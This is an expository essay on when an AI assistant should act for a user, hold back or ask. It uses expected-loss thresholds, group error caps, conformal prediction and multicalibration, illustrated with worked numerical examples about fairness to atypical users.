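Let p be the probability that a user would endorse an action, F the cost of a false endorsement and M the cost of a missed one. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F and holding back has an expected loss of p × M, so acting is better when

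p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false endorsement is nine times as bad as a missed one, the assistant should act only when p is above 90%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which gives the majority default.

The assistant can often ask the user, too. If a question causes the user a loss of K in time and attention, and she answers it correctly, asking is best when K is smaller than both the expected loss from acting and the expected loss from holding back. With F = 9, M = 1 and K = 0.3, the assistant should hold back when p is below 30%, act when p is above about 97%, and ask in between.

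Users sometimes give wrong answers, especially when they are in a hurry. *CAPTURE* (2026) allows for this in a formal model where the assistant can accept, reject or ask, and each answer has a fixed chance of being wrong. If that chance is 5% and p is 90%, wrong answers add 0.09 to the expected loss from asking. The total is then 0.39, still well below the 0.9 for either acting or holding back. The 5% is invented, and *CAPTURE* offers no evidence on how accurate real answers are.

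Researchers have begun to build this comparison into language-model agents. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the effort of giving it. They tested the rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, where it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule but penalizes messages by length. The penalty is zero up to a word limit, then rises to 1 at twice the limit. A language model played the user in those tests, so they don't show how much questions bother real people. A penalty based on length also doesn't account for how many short questions someone has already answered that day. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect of an interruption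 depended on its timing, so a single value of K is a simplification.

The rule works for a person only if p is right for people like her. Suppose a predictor gives each of 100 people a 92% chance of endorsement. Of the 90 with a common background, 86 would agree, but of the ten with an unusual background, only six would. The predictor is calibrated over all 100, and if asking is impossible, the assistant acts for everybody. For the ten, this causes four false endorsements and a total loss of 36, whereas holding back would have caused a loss of 6. If the predictor had given the two groups their true probabilities, about 96% and 60%, the total loss for all 100 people would have fallen from 72 to 42, and the whole benefit would have gone to the ten.

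The weights given to errors can also be wrong for a particular person, because using one set for everyone defaults to what matters to the majority. Most users may not mind much if a shop learns their address, but someone hiding from a violent former partner minds a great deal. If she considers a disclosure 99 times as bad as a missed delivery, her threshold for sharing the address is 99%, and an assistant that uses the average ratio will act too readily for her even if it predicts her answers well.

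### How an average hides unequal errors

Suppose a company allows five false endorsements per 100 requests. For 90% of its users the rate is 3%, and for the other 10% it is 23%. The average is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%

so the company meets its limit, although the smaller group suffers nearly eight times as many errors per request. If the company then improves the assistant for the larger group, lowering its rate to 2%, the smaller group's rate could rise to 32% without breaking the limit.

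A limit per request also gives little protection against rare errors that always affect the same kind of person. If 4% of users would refuse some action, an assistant that always takes it meets a 5% limit but is wrong about all of those users.

### Four ways to divide the limit

The company could keep the single overall limit. It is easy to check, requires no personal data beyond the answers, and lets the assistant ask the fewest questions. It is probably enough if errors fall evenly, but it still allows the 3% and 23% split.

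A cap for each group would require the company to bring the 23% down to 5%, either by predicting better or by asking more. This directly addresses the inequality between groups, but the company has to know who belongs to which group and check enough cases in each. The cap also doesn't protect people who disagree with their own group, since the assistant can misread a few dissenters every time and stay within it.

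A cap on errors for each person over many decisions avoids the need for groups. For example, if the assistant makes 100 decisions for any user, no more than five may be false endorsements. This would reveal someone whom the assistant repeatedly misreads, even if she has no unusual demographic trait. But the company learns about an error only if she notices and objects, after the error has happened. Some users would also appear badly served just by chance. A user whose true error rate is 5% has a 7.5% chance of three or more errors in 20 requests, so this would happen to about 75 of every 1,000 such users.

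The company could instead limit total harm, weighting each error by the harm it does. If a wrong lunch order has a weight of 0.1 and a disclosed address has a weight of 9, one disclosure uses up as much of the limit as 90 wrong lunch orders. This keeps the company from meeting its limit by being very accurate about trivial things and careless about serious ones. However, somebody has to choose the weights. A total can also hide unequal treatment, just as an average can, because the company could concentrate all the harm on a few people.

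A sensible policy would probably combine these limits. The company could weight errors by harm, cap the weighted total for each group it can measure, and use a personal cap to find people the group figures miss.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

The simplest way to stay within a limit is to set a confidence threshold and act only on predictions above it. In the earlier 80/20 example with one personal cue per person, the chance of agreement is 92% for the 65 people with a "yes" cue and 57% for the 35 with a "no" cue. An assistant with a 90% threshold acts for the 65 and asks the other 35. False endorsements fall from 20 to 5, and the share of refusers who suffer one falls from 100% to 25%.

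Abstention works this well only if the predictor is less confident when it is wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested that condition on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Each dataset contained a misleading clue that usually, but not always, went with the right answer. The researchers grouped the examples by right answer and clue, and gradually raised the confidence threshold.

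In one dataset, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and words such as "not" were the misleading clue. When the model abstained on half of all examples, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-predicted group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, raising the threshold made the model less accurate for the worst group, because its most confident predictions for that group were the most likely to be wrong. On that group, the models did substantially worse than they would have if the same number of right and wrong predictions had been spread without regard to group.

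None of these tasks involved preferences, but the same thing could easily happen when predicting them. A language model that follows a person's demographic profile instead of her own answers, as in the test with swapped profiles, could be confidently wrong about her if she doesn't fit the profile.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when they first trained models to be similarly accurate across groups. That training requires group labels, which a company may not have.

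Even when abstention reduces errors, it can affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be more uncertain about under-represented groups, but this does not always happen. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicted pupils' answers to maths questions and abstained on a fifth. The rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, but it rose from 15–18% in the younger years to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because the questions were harder. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove that a threshold treats groups equally at every setting only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. They tested models that match images to text and found that changing how they calculated confidence had different effects on different datasets, so a company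 would have to test on its own data.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a method that would abstain less often on small groups. It withholds a prediction only when there is enough evidence to reject both "yes" and "no" as the single answer for a subgroup. A large, evenly divided group would meet that test, but a group with very little data would not, so the model would still make a prediction about its members. This makes sense if people lose something whenever the model makes no prediction. But an assistant that is about to disclose someone's data has reason to ask when it has little evidence, so this method would be wrong to predict for small groups.

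### Guarantees from held-out answers

A confidence threshold chosen by judgment gives no assurance about how many errors will follow. *Conformal prediction* provides one by testing the model on people whose real answers are known. For a yes-or-no question and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Collect real answers from 99 users, and don't use them to train the model.
2. Give each user a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to her real answer.
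3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest.
4. For a new user, keep every answer whose score is no higher than that value.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.7. The assistant then keeps any answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives "yes" 80%, only "yes" remains and the assistant can act, but if it gives "yes" 60%, both answers remain and the assistant should ask. Averaged over users, the answers kept will include the real one at least 90% of the time, as long as new users come from the same population as the 99. This holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model will leave both answers more often.

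The share of the assistant's actions that are wrong can exceed the limit on its overall error rate. If both answers remain possible for half the users, the assistant can't be wrong about them, and all the errors fall on the other half, where it acts. A 10% overall error rate could then mean that 20% of its actions are wrong. To limit the share of wrong actions, an operator has to measure errors only among the cases where the assistant acts.

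The 90% is also an average over everyone. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, propose carrying out the last steps separately for each group, so that each group gets its own cutoff. They tested this on a survey of 15,656 Americans, predicting a range for how much each person used medical services.

| | Non-white people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Real value inside the range, one cutoff | 92.0% | 87.1% |
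| Real value inside the range, separate cutoffs | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Average width of range, one cutoff | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Average width of range, separate cutoffs | 2.74 | 3.15 |

The separate cutoffs equalised reliability by giving white people wider, less informative ranges. Romano and colleagues consider the difference in width useful information because it may prompt someone to collect better data. A different model, which estimated the edges of the range directly, reached nearly equal reliability with one cutoff (90.5% and 89.4%), so better estimates of uncertainty can partly replace separate cutoffs.

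Separate cutoffs require each person to belong to exactly one group, but a user may be elderly, Catholic and Mexican. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend the guarantee to groups that overlap. In the simpler version of their method, the real answer is included at least 90% of the time for every group on the list, and at most

90% + (number of groups) ÷ [(n + 1) × group's share of the population]

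where n is the number of people with known answers. With 20 groups and 1,000 people, the upper figure is about 94% for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 5%, the formula gives 130%, which is no limit at all. The method may therefore be far too cautious with a small group, keeping both answers nearly every time and asking its members about everything. A randomised version hits 90% exactly. But no method can guarantee 90% for every individual without assumptions about the population, as Gibbs and colleagues explain, so somebody has to decide which groups go on the list.

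*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) gives each group its own limit on errors among the questions a model answers. The method was tested on multiple-choice exams, with groups defined by subject and difficulty instead of by people. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, a single overall threshold let at least one group exceed the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. With group limits, two models never exceeded it in 500 trials on the easier exam, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder exam, one of them answered no questions. If a group is too small to have its own threshold, the method uses that of a larger group containing it. An atypical user's error rate could then exceed the limit even when the larger group's does not, which is the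 problem separate limits were meant to solve.

### A guarantee for people who would refuse

A company can't tell in advance which new users hold a rare view, but it knows the answers of the people it used to set the cutoff. It can set one cutoff from those who refused and another from those who agreed. For a new user, it keeps "no" as a possible answer unless the model gives "no" a lower probability than it did for nearly all the known refusers. At least 90% of refusers would then keep the chance to say no. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version that groups similar answers into clusters and sets a cutoff for each cluster, though clustering isn't needed when there are only two answers.

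Meeting the limit takes many more questions. In the 80/20 example, the assistant already asks the 15 refusers with a "no" cue, and to reach 90% of the refusers it has to ask three of the other five. It can't tell those five from the 60 people who have the same "yes" cue and would agree, so it has to ask 60% of all 65, chosen at random. This raises the number of questions from 35 to 74 per 100 people.

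*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) goes further and requires equal reliability across demographic groups among people with the same real answer, so that predictions are as reliable for refusers in one group as for refusers in another. This requirement generally conflicts with equal reliability for each group as a whole, much as the fairness criteria discussed earlier conflict with each other.

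### Equal guarantees with unequal results

A guarantee about which answers remain doesn't ensure that people use them equally well. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and recognising an emotion in a voice. Some participants worked alone. Others saw a model's list of likely answers, built with either one cutoff for everyone or a separate cutoff for each group.

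With separate cutoffs, the lists for photographs were about equally reliable across age groups, but the difference in their average length grew from 0.75 answers to 3.16, and longer lists help people less. Compared with working alone, using the lists raised people's odds of a right answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for those of older people, although the drop was small enough to be chance. With one cutoff, the odds rose by 34% and 8%, respectively. In all three tasks, the benefit differed more between groups with separate cutoffs, and the researchers recommend aiming for lists of equal length instead. Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a larger set of tests, with language models in place of most human participants.

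These results apply most directly when someone else decides for the person. A daughter choosing for her unconscious father learns nothing from a predictor that leaves both "treat" and "don't treat" on the list, and if that happens mostly to patients from small groups, their families get less help. When an assistant can ask its own user, a longer list just means another question, which she can usually answer. Making lists equally long for every group would then mean asking every group equally often, which is a poor aim if the assistant is much less sure about one group.

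### Calibration in many groups at once

*Multicalibration* corrects the probabilities themselves. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a score for how reliable a model's answers are. If medicine is a group, the score should be right on average for medical questions, not just across all questions.

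The usual procedure starts with the model's probabilities and looks for a group and a range of probabilities where predictions differ from people's answers. It shifts those predictions, looks for the next gap, and stops when no gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the example of the 100 people given a 92% chance, it would lower the figure for the ten with an unusual background to about 60%, because only 60% of them agree. An assistant using the cost rule would then stop acting for them.

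Meta already does this in hundreds of models, using a version that Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe in *MCGrad*. This version doesn't need a list of protected groups, and they report that it often improves other measures of performance. These are Meta's own results, and they concern its existing products, not assistants that act for a user.

Multicalibration helps a person only through traits the company can observe. A refuser whose recorded traits match everyone else's will still get a high predicted probability of "yes".

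### Small groups and missing labels

A company can't claim that it keeps errors below 5% in a group until it has checked enough cases. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 cases without an error are enough to support the claim at 95% confidence. If the check finds one error, the company needs 93 cases in total, and if it finds two, 124.

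A group whose true error rate is within the limit can easily fail. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of 59 cases in a row without an error is only 17%. Checking many groups further raises the number of cases needed, because one of the groups may pass by luck. Salem and colleagues divide the permitted risk of a false pass by the number of groups. With 20 groups, each would need 117 cases without an error.

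A group that makes up 5% of 1,000 users has 50 members, too few to pass even if the company asks all of them once. Asking ten people six times each produces 60 cases but mainly shows how the assistant treats those ten. Combining traits makes the groups even smaller. Five traits with two values each divide 1,000 people into 32 groups with an average of 31 members. Refusers are even harder to find in advance. If 4% of people would refuse, a company has to ask about 1,475 people to find 59 refusers.

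Group limits also require the company to record people's religion, race or health, which some users will reasonably not want to disclose. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use such traits, but argue that the information may be necessary to treat people fairly. A company could collect it only from volunteers for an audit and not give it to the assistant. That would protect most users' privacy, but the volunteers may differ from the people who value privacy most. Those are the users for whom false endorsements about data matter.

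### Who has to answer the questions

Every method that reduces errors by asking will ask atypical people more often. In the 80/20 example with a 90% threshold, the assistant asks 75% of the people who would refuse and 25% of those who would agree. Liu and colleagues mention the *deferral gap*, which measures the difference between groups in how often a system hands over the decision.

Answering an assistant's question is usually better than having it misrepresent you. Still, someone who has to confirm every purchase gets less from the assistant than a neighbour whose purchases it gets right without asking. Questions can also reveal private information. If colleagues see that an employee's assistant always checks before ordering her lunch, they may guess that she has a religious or medical reason.

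The burden of answering questions shrinks if the assistant remembers each answer and treats it as an instruction. The assistant can also ask about several future requests at once, when the user has time. If a company questions a small random sample of all its users, including those the assistant is confident about, it spreads the questions more evenly and collects the answers it needs to check the assistant's predictions. These measures seem more promising than asking every group equally often, which would either waste the majority's time or leave errors about the minority uncorrected.

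### Levelling down

If the company aimed only for equal error rates, it could make the assistant worse for the larger group until that group's error rate also reached 23%, even though nobody would be better off. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and many consider it a decisive objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

The problem also arises in practice. According to *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues observed in 2023 that methods for enforcing fairness often achieve it partly by increasing harm to other groups. They proposed limiting the rate of harm instead, an approach known as levelling up. The group cap described above works this way, since it requires the company to lower the 23% to 5% and gives it no reason to raise the 3%.

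*Resource-constrained Fairness* explains that limited resources prevent a system from levelling up by selecting everyone, even if people suffer when they aren't selected. An assistant could similarly eliminate false endorsements by asking users about everything, but this would make it nearly useless. Its limited resource is its users' patience, so a cap on errors makes sense only together with some limit on questions.

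*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up doesn't specify what should reach the minimum. A company could set a minimum for accuracy, for the share of refusers it identifies correctly, or for how much users benefit overall, and a group might meet one minimum but not another. The paper also defends comparing groups to detect structural injustice. The gap between 3% and 23% is then a reason to investigate, and nobody has to close it by harming the larger group.

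Another reply keeps equality as an aim but rules out levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal expected benefits with a baseline for each group, set at what the group would have without any fairness requirement. The larger group would then keep its 3% error rate, and predictions for the smaller group would have to improve until it was equally well off. This is attractive if better data can achieve it, but otherwise the only way to reduce the smaller group's error rate to 3% may be to ask its members so many questions that they are still worse off.

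Philosophers who value equality usually value welfare too, so they can say that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection still leaves equality very little weight in that overall judgment. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* looks for a better answer in moral theories on which outcomes aren't all that matters in judging an action. On such a view, a company might owe its users equal concern and could fail in that duty by neglecting errors for the smaller group, even if a 23% error rate for everyone would not be better in any respect.

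Temporary levelling down may have a practical justification. If a regulator made a company withhold a feature from everyone until its errors were within the cap for each group, the larger group would lose the feature for a while and the smaller group would gain nothing immediately. But the company would have a strong reason to fix the errors, which it wouldn't have if it could sell the feature to the 90% in the meantime.

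### A budget for 1,000 people

Suppose an assistant serves 1,000 people, and couriers often ask it for a customer's mobile number. All the figures are invented. In one group, 27 of 900 people would refuse to share the number, and in the other, 23 of 100 would. As before, the penalty is 9 for a false endorsement, 1 for a missed endorsement and 0.3 for a question.

The company has a cue that flags likely refusers. It flags 100 people in the larger group, including 15 of the 27 refusers, and 40 in the smaller group, including 18 of the 23 refusers. The assistant shares the number of anyone it doesn't ask. The company allows at most five false endorsements per 100 requests in either group.

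| Whom the assistant asks | Questions, larger group | Questions, smaller group | False endorsements, larger group | False endorsements, smaller group | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 27 (3%) | 23 (23%) | 450 |
| Flagged people | 100 | 40 | 12 (1.3%) | 5 (5%) | 195 |
| Flagged people and all of the smaller group | 100 | 100 | 12 (1.3%) | 0 | 168 |
| Everybody | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

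Asking nobody would satisfy an overall limit of 5% but not the group cap. Asking the flagged people barely satisfies the cap and cuts the loss by more than half. If the company had set its limit per action instead of per request, this plan would fail, because the assistant acts for only 60 people in the smaller group, and five of them (8.3%) would refuse.

By the cost rule, the assistant should ask those 60 people as well, because acting for one of them has an expected loss of 0.75, while asking a question counts as a loss of 0.3. Asking them gives the lowest total in the table, but everyone in the smaller group has to answer a question, compared with one person in nine in the larger group. If the assistant stores the answers, each person answers only once. With 20 courier requests per user each year, the assistant would ask 200 questions for 20,000 requests. The company could ask again after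 a year in case people have changed their minds.

The 12 unflagged refusers in the larger group are still unprotected. The company knows of no unusual trait in them, and without some further measure the assistant would give out their numbers 240 times a year. A personal cap can help them. The assistant tells each user whenever it has shared her number, and treats one objection as a standing refusal. If each of the 12 has an even chance of noticing the message each time, her number will be shared about twice before she objects, which makes about 24 disclosures for all 12.

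The company should also check its figures for the 800 unflagged people. It could ask 124 of them, chosen at random, whether they approve of sharing their number. If no more than two refuse, it can be 95% confident that the refusal rate among the 800 is below 5%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the check has about a 71% chance of passing. If the check fails, the company can ask more people before it changes the threshold.

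The same budget would be too loose for passport numbers. Suppose the same people would refuse, but the loss from a false endorsement is 90 instead of 9. Acting for an unflagged person in the larger group now has an expected loss of 1.35, so the assistant should ask all 1,000 users. If it can't reach one of them, it should act only if the probability of endorsement is above 98.9%, and even for unflagged people in the larger group the probability is only 98.5%. So it would withhold the passport number of the traveller on the train.
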